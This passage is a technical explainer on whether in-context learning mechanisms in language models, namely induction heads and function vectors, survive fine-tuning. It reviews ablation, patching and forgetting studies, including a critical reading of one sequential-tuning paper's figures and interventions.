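# Do induction heads and function vectors survive the fine-tuning of language models?

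## How a model learns from examples in its prompt, and what it would mean for the mechanism to survive

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from examples or other information in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, illustrate it with the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model can complete with "Yellow". The prompt never names the task, but its two demonstrations (worked input-output examples) are enough to identify it. Researchers usually measure this ability by accuracy on a set of such prompts, which is called few-shot accuracy when each prompt contains several demonstrations and zero-shot accuracy when it contains none.

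Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a narrower body of text. It changes the model's weights and can lower few-shot accuracy even on tasks that the new training didn't include. When accuracy drops, the model may have lost the parts that infer a task from demonstrations, or it may still have them while later layers no longer respond to their output. Research into the internals of language models has identified two candidates for those parts. Induction heads match a pattern earlier in the prompt and copy what came next. Function vectors are activations that encode which task the demonstrations show. Both have fairly precise definitions and standard tests, so a researcher can look for them before and after fine-tuning, although it is less clear what should count as finding them again.

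### Attention heads and the residual stream

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. A layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the vector at the last token after layer ℓ as

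$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_{j} a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of the feed-forward block and $a_{\ell j}$ the output of the j-th head. Since the layer only adds terms, a researcher can delete one head's term, or swap in a term from another run, and watch what the later layers do with the altered sum.

A head does two separable jobs. Its query-key weights set where it looks: they give every earlier token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one. Its value weights set what it reads from those places. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, put both into one expression for the head's output:

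$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{x\,W_{QK}\,x^{T}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right) x\,W_{OV}$$

Here $x$ holds the vectors of all tokens, $d$ is the size of the head, and $M$ is a mask that blocks attention to later tokens. $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices, and $W_{OV}$ combines the value matrix with the projection back into the residual stream. Training can change one of these matrices without changing the other. In the fruit prompt, damage to $W_{QK}$ might make the final arrow attend less to "Red" and "Green", while damage to $W_{OV}$ might leave the attention unchanged but corrupt the information the head writes to the residual stream.

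### Induction heads

When a sequence contains A, then B, and later A again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers produce this effect.

The first is a previous-token head in an earlier layer. At each position, it attends to the previous token and writes that token's identity into the residual stream, so the position of B carries a mark meaning "A came before me". The second is the induction head. When the model reaches the second A, this head's query encodes A, and its keys encode the marks left by the earlier head. The query best matches the key at B's position, so the head attends there. Its value weights then read B and raise its logit, the score the model gives B as the next token. A single layer cannot do this because, without the earlier head's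 mark, the attention score depends only on the two tokens being compared, and nothing at B's position shows that it follows A. Some models use a different mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of heads that find the earlier A, copy its position, and shift it forward by one.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. But a literal induction head gives the wrong answer on the fruit prompt. The final arrow matches two earlier arrows, which "Red" and "Green" followed, so the head promotes those two words, which are the right kind of answer but not the correct one. For this reason, Olsson and colleagues proposed that larger models contain a fuzzy version, which matches tokens that are merely similar and promotes something similar to what followed them. They followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one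 layer, induction heads formed during the same short window in which the model became much better at using its context. In small models without feed-forward blocks, they also showed, by removing heads, that induction heads caused the improvement. For large models, as they acknowledged, the evidence was correlational.

The standard detector is the prefix-matching score. Olsson and colleagues generated 25 random tokens, repeated the string four times, and averaged the attention that a head pays from each token to the one that followed the same token in earlier repeats. Random tokens rule out ordinary language statistics as an explanation. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used 50 random tokens $r_1,\dots,r_{50}$ followed by a copy $r'_1,\dots,r'_{50}$, and computed

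$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{\,r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

where $a$ is the attention weight from the repeated token to the successor of its first occurrence. They averaged over 1,000 random strings and scaled the result to lie between 0 and 1. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 1,024 heads, Crosbie and Shutova found that about 3% of heads score 0.3 or more, with a few as high as 0.98.

The prefix-matching score measures only the query-key side of a head, which determines where it attends. A head with corrupted value weights would still attend to B and score well, but copy nothing useful. Olsson and colleagues measured copying separately. Many later authors, including Crosbie and Shutova, rely on prefix matching alone and say that it is a proxy.

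### Function vectors and task vectors

The second mechanism concerns the task as a whole. Todd and colleagues found it using activation patching, which means replacing an activation in one run of the model with its value from another run to see what the activation causes.

They began with few-shot prompts $P_t$ for a task $t$ that the model answers correctly, and averaged each head's output at the last token:

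$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Next they shuffled the answers among the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer shows a consistent task. On such a corrupted prompt $\tilde p$ the model has less to go on. They replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured how much probability the correct answer $y$ regained:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

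Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability of $y$, and CIE stands for causal indirect effect. Averaging over prompts and tasks gives each head one score, and the top scorers form a set $\mathcal A$. These are the function-vector heads. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the set had ten members, mostly in the early-middle layers, and at the last token they attended chiefly to the answers in the demonstrations. The function vector for a task is the sum of their averages:

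$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

To use the function vector $v_t$, one adds it to the residual stream at some layer while the model reads a prompt with no demonstrations. For example, adding a vector built from prompts that pair objects with their colours should make the model complete "Corn →" with "Yellow".

Across six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English-to-French translation, adding the vector at about a third of the model's depth raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% on zero-shot prompts and from 39.1% to 90.8% on prompts with shuffled answers. Llama 2 70B's zero-shot accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. All these figures count only queries that the model gets right with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector reproduces. Adding the average of the whole residual stream instead gave GPT-J a zero-shot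 accuracy of only 9.5%, which suggests that the choice of heads matters. The vector also loses most of its effect when added in late layers, because it triggers a computation that later layers must carry out.

Hendel and colleagues had meanwhile found a similar vector, the task vector, without selecting attention heads. They ran a few-shot prompt with a dummy query ("Plum" in place of "Corn") to keep information about the real query out of the vector. They then took the entire residual-stream vector at the final arrow in a middle layer and used it to overwrite the vector at the same place in a run on "Corn →" alone. Across 18 tasks and several open models, this preserved about 80–90% of ordinary few-shot accuracy, compared with 10–20% for the same query-only prompts without the patch. When the prompt's demonstrations put verbs in the past tense but the patched vector was for the "-ing" form,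 the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

A function vector is a sum of selected head outputs that researchers add to the model's hidden state, while Hendel's task vector is a full hidden state that they substitute for the existing one. This difference matters less than the two meanings of "task vector". Ilharco and colleagues had already coined the term for a fine-tuned model's weights minus those of the model it came from, and Hendel and colleagues acknowledge the overlap in a footnote. Papers on fine-tuning use both senses, sometimes within a page of each other, and a finding about weight differences implies nothing about the activation that a few-shot prompt produces.

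### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

Patching shows that an output is enough to restore an answer. Ablation tests whether the model needs that output. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over many prompts, which removes what is specific to the current prompt and keeps the inputs to later layers within their normal range. The choice of method can change the result. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied heads that support the right answer on two families of labelling rules. Zero ablation of these heads lowered accuracy on both families, but mean ablation lowered it on one and raised it on the other.

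Crosbie and Shutova made the strongest case for induction heads. They ranked all heads in Llama-3-8B and in InternLM2-20B, a larger open model, by prefix-matching score and mean-ablated the top 1% or 3%. Their main tasks were abstract. In one, the model had to label strings that repeat a pair of letters, such as "X H X H", as "Foo" and random strings as "Bar". With ten demonstrations, Llama-3-8B scored 91.3%. Ablating the top 1% of heads, roughly ten of them, lowered its score to 59.7%. This 31.6-point loss was the largest at that level of ablation. Ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers lowered the score only to 85.9%. At 3%, the score fell to 51.5%, about chance. InternLM2-20B lost less, at most 18.2 points at 1% and 36.0 at 3%.

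Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier (attention knockout). On the letter-pair task, this caused most of the drop that removing the heads did, lowering Llama-3-8B's accuracy to 65.3%. In InternLM2-20B, it usually hurt more than removing them. So the damage comes largely from losing the induction pattern. Ablating 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B also eliminated the benefit of ten demonstrations on a task with ordinary text, classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

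Yin and Steinhardt interpret such results differently. They scored every head in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, for induction and for function-vector effect. The top 2% of heads on each score had no overlap in seven models and 5–15% overlap in the other five. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head is at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Ablating the top induction heads will therefore also remove some function-vector heads.

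They addressed this by ablating one kind of head while sparing the top 2% of the other. In models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads this way hurt performance on 19 tasks, with ten demonstrations each, about as much as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still hurt performance seriously, and the gap between the two kinds widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally. Olsson and colleagues had used a different measure, which was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads hurt that measure more than removing function-vector heads did. Much of the earlier disagreement therefore came from using the term "in-context learning" for two different measurements.

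This weakens Crosbie and Shutova's claim without refuting it. They did not exclude function-vector heads from their ablation, so those heads may account for some of the 31.6 points. But the later comparison did not include their models, and a model can solve their letter puzzles with meaningless labels by finding a similar earlier string and copying its label, which is almost the definition of induction. That method helps much less with antonyms and capitals. How much a model relies on each type of head also depends on how developers build it. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), Kapl, Maile and colleagues trained three models of the 3-billion-parameter class on the same 100 billion tokens: an ordinary 36-layer one, one that grew by duplicating its middle layers during training, and one that runs a block of layers twice. Ablating the heads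 with the highest induction scores reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one, though function-vector heads remained important too.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models, a family with public checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had scored high for induction early on, then lost that score as their function-vector score rose. No head was seen to make the opposite change. Induction may be a step towards a better mechanism that replaces it, or these heads may do both jobs at once, with their induction scores falling because their attention has spread. Yin and Steinhardt lean towards the first explanation, since removing function-vector heads with little induction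 behaviour still hurts performance a great deal. Under either explanation, the same head can change what it does during ordinary training.

### How demonstrations build the vector

A function vector averaged over a hundred prompts says little about what happens within one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, looked inside single prompts, mainly in Google's Gemma-2-2B. They masked attention so that the last token could see the query and one demonstration only, recorded the vector that resulted, and did this for each demonstration in turn. A weighted sum of these partial vectors,

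$$v \approx \sum_{i} w_i v_i$$

came very close to the vector from the full prompt, with a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Injected into zero-shot prompts, the reconstruction also recovered most of the original's effect. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) had conjectured the same form for Hendel's task vectors. For the fruit prompt, then, the vector at the last arrow is roughly a share of what "Apple → Red" contributes plus a share of what "Lime → Green" contributes.

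Attention determines how much each demonstration contributes, and it weights some more than others. A demonstration like "put → put" fits both "past tense" and "copy the word", so it does little to distinguish the two tasks. In prompts that mixed such ambiguous demonstrations with clear ones, the function-vector heads attended more to the clear ones, and more so when demonstrations could exchange information. On a past-tense task with ten demonstrations, that exchange raised the share of attention on the clear demonstrations from 32% to 61%.

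Wang and colleagues then asked whether the exchange improves the vector by redirecting attention or by changing the values the heads read. They took query-key activations from a run with or without the exchange, did the same for the values, and tested all four combinations. Redirecting attention accounted for most of the gain and helped more consistently than changing the values, which sometimes helped and sometimes did harm. If the same holds under fine-tuning, a modest shift in query-key weights could damage the vector even when each demonstration's own contribution is still sound.

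The vector also captures some tasks only partly. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 simple tasks on three sizes of Gemma 3. For 12 of them, task vectors taken after more demonstrations worked better. In the other two, the model had to count the colours or the fruits in a list of three words. The models improved at these with more demonstrations, but patched vectors recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy, so one activation at one token did not hold everything the models had learned about counting.

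Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, give an algebraic reason to expect such gaps. Split the tokens that a head attends to into demonstrations and everything else. The head's output $u$ then satisfies, exactly,

$$u = w\,u' + b$$

where $u'$ is what the head would output if it could not see the demonstrations, $w$ is the fraction of attention that stays on the other tokens, and $b$ is what the head reads from the demonstrations. Demonstrations therefore do two things: they add a vector, and they turn down the head's response to the rest of the prompt. A fixed added vector captures the first effect and misses the second, which depends on the query. In tests on four models, fixed vectors did well on tasks such as translation and capitalisation and fell short on multi-step reasoning. An intact function vector is good evidence about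 word-to-word tasks and weak evidence about the use of worked solutions in mathematics.

### Four senses of survival

"The mechanism survives fine-tuning" can mean at least four things, and each requires a different comparison with the base model (the model before fine-tuning).

1. The same heads carry the function. One scores all heads in both models and compares the top of the two rankings.
2. The heads' outputs are unchanged. One runs both models on the same prompts and measures how similar the resulting vectors are.
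3. The outputs still have the same causal effect. One patches or ablates them in the fine-tuned model and checks whether answers move as much as before.
4. Few-shot accuracy is the same. One counts right answers and looks at no internals at all.

A ranking of heads can easily stay the same while the heads' outputs change, because it measures only which heads matter most. Wang and colleagues used the same set of function-vector heads throughout, and blocking the exchange of information between demonstrations alone changed the vector those heads produced and how well it worked. Fine-tuning could do the same by shifting attention, even if every head kept its rank.

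A function vector can stay the same and still lose its effect if a later part of the model breaks. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that adding a function vector to Gemma-2-2B raised zero-shot accuracy on sequences with the pattern ABA from 1% to 86%, but the same vector raised it to only 13% when nine later read-out heads were set to zero. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, likewise found that injected task vectors act mainly through the value and output weights of later attention heads, and that a small number of heads account for most of the effect. A comparison limited to the heads that write the vector would miss damage in the heads that use it.

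Conversely, the effect can persist while the outputs change. Yang and colleagues trained vectors by gradient descent instead of extracting them from few-shot prompts, and these vectors did as well as real demonstrations or better. Because more than one vector can make a model do the same task, low similarity between the base model's vector and the fine-tuned model's is a reason to run the causal test but does not prove loss. A probe, a small classifier trained to identify the task from the activations, provides even weaker evidence. Li and colleagues could decode the task from tokens throughout the prompt, but only a few tokens, chiefly the colon just before each answer, had activations that made the model do the task when patched elsewhere.

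Fine-tuning could lower few-shot accuracy without weakening the heads that support the correct label, by strengthening other heads that suppress it. Wang sorted task-sensitive heads in three Pythia models into writers, which support the correct label, and cancellers, which suppress it. Zeroing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points in all six settings. In the smallest model, on one rule family, removing the writers lowered the log-probability margin of the correct label by 0.25, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it unchanged. The combined effect of the two groups can therefore be near zero both before and after fine-tuning even if each group's effect has changed a lot.

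Finally, a model can stay accurate after the mechanism has decayed, because it can also get answers from its weights. Kapl and colleagues trained small transformers to label handwritten characters. Each character kept a fixed label and also appeared, labelled, in the prompt, so the models could use either source. Their ability to use the prompt rose early in training, then slowly declined as they stored the labels in their weights. The researchers detected this decline by also testing the models on unfamiliar characters and reassigning the labels in every prompt, so that only the demonstrations could supply the answer. A language model fine-tuned on a task can likewise become worse at learning from the prompt and still score well on few-shot prompts for that task.

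## Function vectors during sequential instruction tuning

A tuned model can answer the tasks it was tuned on from its weights, so a fair test of in-context learning needs tasks that the tuning left out. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on four chat models while tuning each on one task after another. They recorded accuracy with and without demonstrations, tracked the function vectors from stage to stage, and then added or subtracted vectors to see whether accuracy recovered. They concluded that tuning leaves a model's old task abilities in place and changes which of them a prompt activates. Their evidence for the change in activation is fairly good, but their evidence that the abilities stay in place is weaker, partly because of how they tuned the models.

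### Five tasks in a row

Jiang and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-2-13B-chat, Llama-3-8B-chat and Mistral-7B-instruct on SuperNI, a collection of language tasks with written instructions. They built six sequences of five tasks each, usually with 1,000 examples per task and ten passes over them. Each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced. M0, the base model here, is the chat model before this tuning, and M5 is the final model. Every training prompt contains an instruction and a single input, with no demonstrations. They used LoRA, adding small rank-8 matrices to the query and value weights only.

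They tested the models on four tasks that were not in the sequences: HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible of four endings), CommonsenseQA, Alpaca (open-ended instructions) and Object Count. Each test set had 190 items. The score is Rouge-L, which measures word overlap with the reference answer and equals accuracy on multiple-choice tasks. The table gives averages over the four tasks.

| Sequence | Llama-2-7B, zero-shot | Llama-2-7B, 5-shot | Llama-3-8B, 5-shot | Mistral-7B, 5-shot |
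|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 42.2 | 46.6 | 56.3 | 54.0 |
| Classification 1 | 37.8 | 27.0 | 47.7 | 48.2 |
| Classification 2 | 43.9 | 45.5 | 50.8 | 51.4 |
| Generation 1 | 38.9 | 37.1 | 40.1 | 41.3 |
| Generation 2 | 34.5 | 25.0 | 37.6 | 32.2 |
| Mixed 1 | 38.8 | 33.7 | 43.5 | 45.7 |
| Mixed 2 | 43.9 | 34.3 | 42.3 | 49.1 |

In Llama-2-7B-chat, tuning on the first classification sequence lowered the 5-shot average from 46.6 to 27.0 and the zero-shot average from 42.2 to 37.8. Five demonstrations raised the average by 4.3 points before tuning but lowered it by 10.8 afterwards. On HellaSwag, the 5-shot score fell from 58.9 to 24.2, about what guessing among four endings would give.

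The other runs showed the same pattern, though usually to a lesser degree. In all 21 combinations of model and sequence that Jiang and colleagues report, the 5-shot average fell. The zero-shot average rose in six of them and fell by less than the 5-shot average in the other 15. Tuning therefore hurt these models' use of demonstrations more than their ability to follow a bare instruction.

Some sequences did little harm. After the second classification sequence, Llama-2-7B-chat's 5-shot average had fallen by only 1.0 point, which is within the noise for test sets of this size, and its 5-shot HellaSwag score had risen to 67.4. Mistral lost 2.6 points and Llama-3-8B lost 5.6. Llama-2-13B-chat lost just under 5 points after either the first classification sequence or the first mixed sequence, but 12.2 after the first generation sequence.

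Jiang and colleagues attribute much of this variation to task type and report that generation tasks do more damage than classification. That fits Llama-3-8B and Mistral. It doesn't fit Llama-2-7B-chat so well, whose 5-shot score fell 19.6 points after the first classification sequence and 9.5 after the first generation sequence. The variety of tasks within a sequence may also matter. The first classification sequence consists of five sentiment datasets, while the second mixes question answering, sentiment, story titles, ethical judgements and text matching. A model trained on nothing but sentiment for 5,000 examples might come to treat any prompt as a sentiment prompt. But variety can't be the whole explanation either, because the second generation sequence is also varied, running from sentence compression to program execution, and it did the most damage to all three models in the table.

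The averages also include some changes that have little to do with ability. Mistral's zero-shot average rose by 10.3 points after the second classification sequence, mostly because its Object Count score rose from 5.0 to 36.6. Before tuning, it scored 37.9 on Object Count with five demonstrations, so it could evidently count already and probably got the answer format wrong in the zero-shot test.

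One figure in the paper's text needs correcting. To show that few-shot ability suffers more, the paper reports that after the first classification sequence, Llama-2-7B-chat lost 34.7 points on HellaSwag with demonstrations and 8.94 without. In its table, the zero-shot score falls from 57.89 to 47.37, a loss of 10.52. The 8.94 matches the table's entry for the first generation sequence, so it probably comes from the wrong row. With the corrected figure, the few-shot loss is still more than three times the zero-shot loss.

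Accuracy sometimes recovered without any training aimed at restoring it. During the first generation sequence, Llama-2-7B-chat's zero-shot Object Count score fell to 67% of its starting value after the second task, then rose to 122% two tasks later. The model was learning to summarise when the ability returned, so the ability had probably not been erased. This was one reason Jiang and colleagues looked inside the models.

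### How far the vectors and the heads moved

They extracted function vectors in the usual way, from 10-shot prompts and ten causally chosen heads. For the two Llama-2 models, they took the heads from Todd and colleagues' work. For the other two they ran their own search over 15 datasets. They then kept the ten positions fixed throughout the tuning and computed

$$\cos\left(v_t^{0},\, v_t^{j}\right)$$

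where $v_t^{0}$ is the function vector for test task $t$ in the base model and $v_t^{j}$ is the vector from the same heads after stage $j$. This tests whether the heads' outputs have changed, the second of the four senses of survival.

The similarity generally fell when accuracy fell and rose when accuracy recovered. For zero-shot HellaSwag during the first generation sequence, it accounted for most of the variation in the score (R² = 0.873). That figure is based on few data points, since a sequence has only five stages, and the paper chose to highlight this example. Jiang and colleagues therefore also pooled 40 points per test task, from several models, sequences and stages, and plotted 5-shot scores against the similarity. The relation held for HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and Alpaca, but not for Object Count, which they attribute to the lack of forgetting on that task.

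They found that the function vector tracked accuracy better than two simpler measures, the similarity of last-layer activations and the distance between the old and new weights. The result for last-layer activations suggests that the heads chosen by patching carry something that a general measure of drift misses. The comparison with weight distance is less fair. A cosine has the same scale in every model, but a raw distance between weights depends on how many weights there are and how large they are, so pooling several models would blur its relation to accuracy even if that relation were strong within each model.

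The cosine also ignores length, so a vector that kept its direction but shrank to half its size would count as perfectly preserved. Jiang and colleagues averaged only over 10-shot prompts that were answered correctly. If they reapplied that filter to each tuned model, a badly damaged model's vector reflects only the prompts that model still gets right, and the measured drift is probably too small.

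Before each stage, Jiang and colleagues also compared the function vector of the task about to be trained with that of each test task. The less similar the two vectors were, the more the model's performance on the test task later dropped. Earlier work on small networks had found, in contrast, that similar tasks interfered most. Jiang and colleagues suggest that large models have enough capacity to build new functions alongside old ones, and that an unfamiliar new function makes the right old one harder to find.

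The set of causal heads changed less. Jiang and colleagues repeated the search for these heads while Llama-2-7B-chat went through the first generation sequence, and describe the change as slow. Their figure contains six lists of 15 heads (ten according to the caption). Any two lists share between 8 and 12 heads, four heads appear on all six, and the same head in layer 14 always comes first. This is fairly good evidence for survival in the sense that the same heads carry the function, but it comes from one model and one sequence. Training on that sequence lowered the model's 5-shot accuracy by 9.5 points, compared with 19.6 for the sentiment tasks. Also, three of the ten heads used to build the function vectors appear on none of the six lists, so part of the measured drift may come from heads that had little effect on answers.

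In the closest thing to an independent check, the causal heads and function vectors were less stable. Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026), in *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, on a single task and took the same measurements. After training on science entailment (deciding whether one statement follows from another), only 2 of the top 10 causal heads remained in the top 10, and the function vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.28 with the originals. After training on English-French translation, the figures were 3 of 10 and 0.58. By comparison, the slides for Jiang and colleagues' conference talk show similarities of 0.81 and 0.72 after ordinary LoRA tuning.

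Several differences could explain the gap. Gemma3-1B is much smaller, Adila and colleagues used a learning rate ten times the usual one in the LoRA experiments, and full fine-tuning can change every matrix. The damage was also more extreme. After either task, the model's accuracy on WinoGrande fell to nearly zero. Each WinoGrande question has two options, so guessing would give about 50%, and the model had therefore mostly stopped producing either option.

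Adila and colleagues were testing a way to avoid this. They double the width of each feed-forward block by copying its first matrix $W_1$ and halving its second matrix $W_2$, which leaves the output unchanged at the start. If $Y$ is the block's internal activation, the widened block computes

$$Y\cdot\tfrac12 W_2 + Y\cdot\tfrac12 W_2 = Y W_2$$

They then train only the added copies. WinoGrande accuracy barely changed, and the function vectors stayed closer to the originals, at 0.95 after entailment and 0.76 after translation. Yet only 5 of the top 10 heads were the same, although this method changes no attention weights. A head's causal rank therefore depends on the feed-forward blocks around it as well as on its own weights. Some of the turnover may also be sampling noise, since a repeated search on an unchanged model might not return the same ten heads. For both reasons, the number of shared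 heads is weak evidence of whether training damaged them.

### The latent-task account

Members of the same group had already tried to separate a model's knowledge from its interpretation of the prompt. In *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) posed the same questions both as plain continuations, such as "The capital city of Japan is", and as instructions to pick the right option from a list. After Llama-2-7B-chat was trained on a sequence of tasks from another benchmark, TRACE, its average accuracy fell by 10.2 points on the instruction form but rose by 1.9 on the plain form. Accuracy was 14.7 points lower with demonstrations than without. The tuned model had kept the knowledge but become worse at responding in the way the prompt required.

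The 2025 paper puts this into a formula. Suppose that a model, on reading an input $x$, implicitly infers which task $\theta$ it faces and then answers accordingly. The probability of an answer $y$ is then

$$P(y\mid x)=\int P(y\mid x,\theta)\,P(\theta\mid x)\,d\theta$$

The first factor, $P(y\mid x,\theta)$, is the model's ability to carry out a task it has identified. The second, $P(\theta\mid x)$, is its inference of the task from the input. In a few-shot prompt, the demonstrations are added to $x$ as further evidence about $\theta$, which is why they normally help.

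The second factor alone can lower a model's score substantially. Suppose a model answers 80% of HellaSwag questions correctly when it treats them as "choose the ending" and none when it treats them as "name the sentiment". If it infers the right task 90% of the time, it scores 72%. If tuning cuts that rate to 40%, it scores 32%, even though its skill at choosing endings has not changed.

Jiang and colleagues identify $\theta$ with the function vector, and so interpret the drift of the vectors as a change in $P(\theta\mid x)$. They claim that this change is the main cause of forgetting. The function that carries out an old task, they write, is "not overwritten but is instead overshadowed by newly introduced functions".

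The identification is less exact than the formula makes it look. The layers that write the vector correspond roughly to $P(\theta\mid x)$ and the layers that read it to $P(y\mid x,\theta)$, but tuning changes both at once. The group's two papers also differ slightly on where the failure occurs. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues reported that the vector changed only slightly while accuracy fell, and argued that the model's output had stopped depending on it, which would mean that later layers had stopped using it. In 2025, the group reported that the vector itself had drifted in step with the fall in accuracy.

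### Adding and subtracting vectors

Intervening on the vectors could show whether the model has lost the old function or merely fails to activate it. Supplying the right vector from outside should restore accuracy if the function is intact and have no effect if it is gone.

Jiang and colleagues took the function vector of each test task from the base model and added it to the tuned model's residual stream. They tried layers 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 and reported the best result. Adding the vector raised Llama-2-7B-chat's accuracy on HellaSwag by an average of 7.3 points during the first generation sequence.

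In the second intervention, they computed the function vector of the task the model had just learned after each stage, and subtracted it while the model worked on a test task. After the last stage of the first classification sequence, this raised the HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1. The subtracted vector came from a sentiment task and contained nothing about choosing endings, which is what HellaSwag tests, so the gain suggests that the tuned model was applying some of its sentiment processing to unrelated prompts.

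*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found a comparable effect by another route.

That 2025 paper measured the average difference between a narrowly tuned model's activations and its base model's, then reset the tuned model's activations to the base model's value along that direction. In two of the models tested, including Qwen3 1.7B, this improved the prediction of ordinary pretraining text, while resetting random difference directions had almost no effect. So a constant bias towards the tuning data can measurably worsen prediction of unrelated text, though the experiment did not test few-shot accuracy.

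The size of the gains in the 2025 interventions is uncertain. With 190 questions, a score between 40% and 50% has a standard error of about 3.6 points, and the rise from 39.5 to 49.1 amounts to about 18 questions. Picking the best of five layers also biases the result upward. If the five results differed only by independent noise, the best would still beat their average by about 4 points. They share the same questions, so the real bias is probably smaller, but it could account for a fair part of a 7-point gain. Measuring recovery also requires knowing how the same vector affects HellaSwag accuracy in the base model, because function vectors raise zero-shot accuracy in untuned models too, as Jiang and colleagues showed on antonyms and other tasks. Only the gain beyond the base model's counts as recovery.

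A bigger uncertainty is whether the interventions ran with or without demonstrations, which the paper never states. Zero-shot prompts are more likely. The paper describes the intervention as turning $P(y\mid x)$ into $P(y\mid x,\theta)$, whereas elsewhere it writes $[p,x]$ when demonstrations $p$ precede the input. The slides also label the causal test "Zero-shot intervention", and the 2024 paper explicitly added its vectors to zero-shot inputs. The scores don't settle the question, because the table gives HellaSwag as 47.4 zero-shot and 24.2 5-shot after the first classification sequence, while the intervention starts from 39.5.

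If so, the interventions concern the smaller of the two losses. They suggest that the tuned model can still do HellaSwag from an instruction alone when something steers it towards the right task. They don't explain why five demonstrations, which should also steer it that way, made the model worse. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a distorted mapping from demonstrations to the task. Their evidence is a correlation. During the first generation sequence, 5-shot performance on CommonsenseQA fell faster than zero-shot performance while the vector was shifting, and recovered once the vector stabilised.

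A simple, direct test would be to add the base model's function vector to the tuned model's activations on a 5-shot prompt, much as Todd and colleagues did with prompts whose answers they had shuffled. If the HellaSwag score rose from 24.2 back towards 58.9, the problem would be that the tuned model fails to compute the vector from the demonstrations. If the score stayed near 24.2, the problem would more likely be in later layers, or the demonstrations would be interfering in a way that adding one vector can't cancel.

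### Training that holds the vectors in place

The better evidence about few-shot prompts comes from a training method. If drifting vectors cause the loss, then preventing the drift should prevent the loss. Function-vector-guided training adds two penalties to the ordinary language-modelling loss. The first keeps the outputs of the ten function-vector heads close to what they were before the current task:

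$$L_{FV}=\sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal A}\left\lVert a^{\,\text{prev}}_{\ell j}(x)-a_{\ell j}(x)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is a training input, $a_{\ell j}$ is a head's output at the last token, and "prev" marks the model as the previous stage left it. The second penalty concerns the model's predictions:

$$L_{KL}=\mathrm{KL}\left[\,P(\cdot\mid x)\;\big\|\;P_{\text{prev}}(\cdot\mid x;\; h_9 := h_9+v_T)\,\right]$$

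KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The target distribution comes from the previous model with the new task's function vector $v_T$ added at layer 9. The penalty therefore encourages the model to learn to perform the new task as the previous model would if steered by that vector. The total loss is the language-modelling loss plus $L_{FV}$ plus 0.08 times $L_{KL}$, with weights chosen by a search over six values.

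For these experiments, Jiang and colleagues expanded the test set to seven tasks, so the averages differ from those in the first table. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the first classification sequence lowered the 5-shot average from 54.4 to 27.7 under ordinary LoRA tuning, but only to 53.2 under guided training. The zero-shot average fell from 49.9 to 45.8 under ordinary tuning and to 49.8 under guided training. The model's score on the tasks it was learning was slightly higher with guided training, at 85.5 compared with 83.8.

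Model averaging, included as a comparison, blends the tuned weights with the original ones, here at a ratio of 0.2. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed, so blending only scales down the update. The table gives 5-shot averages.

| Model and sequence | Before tuning | LoRA | LoRA, then averaging | LoRA with guided training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
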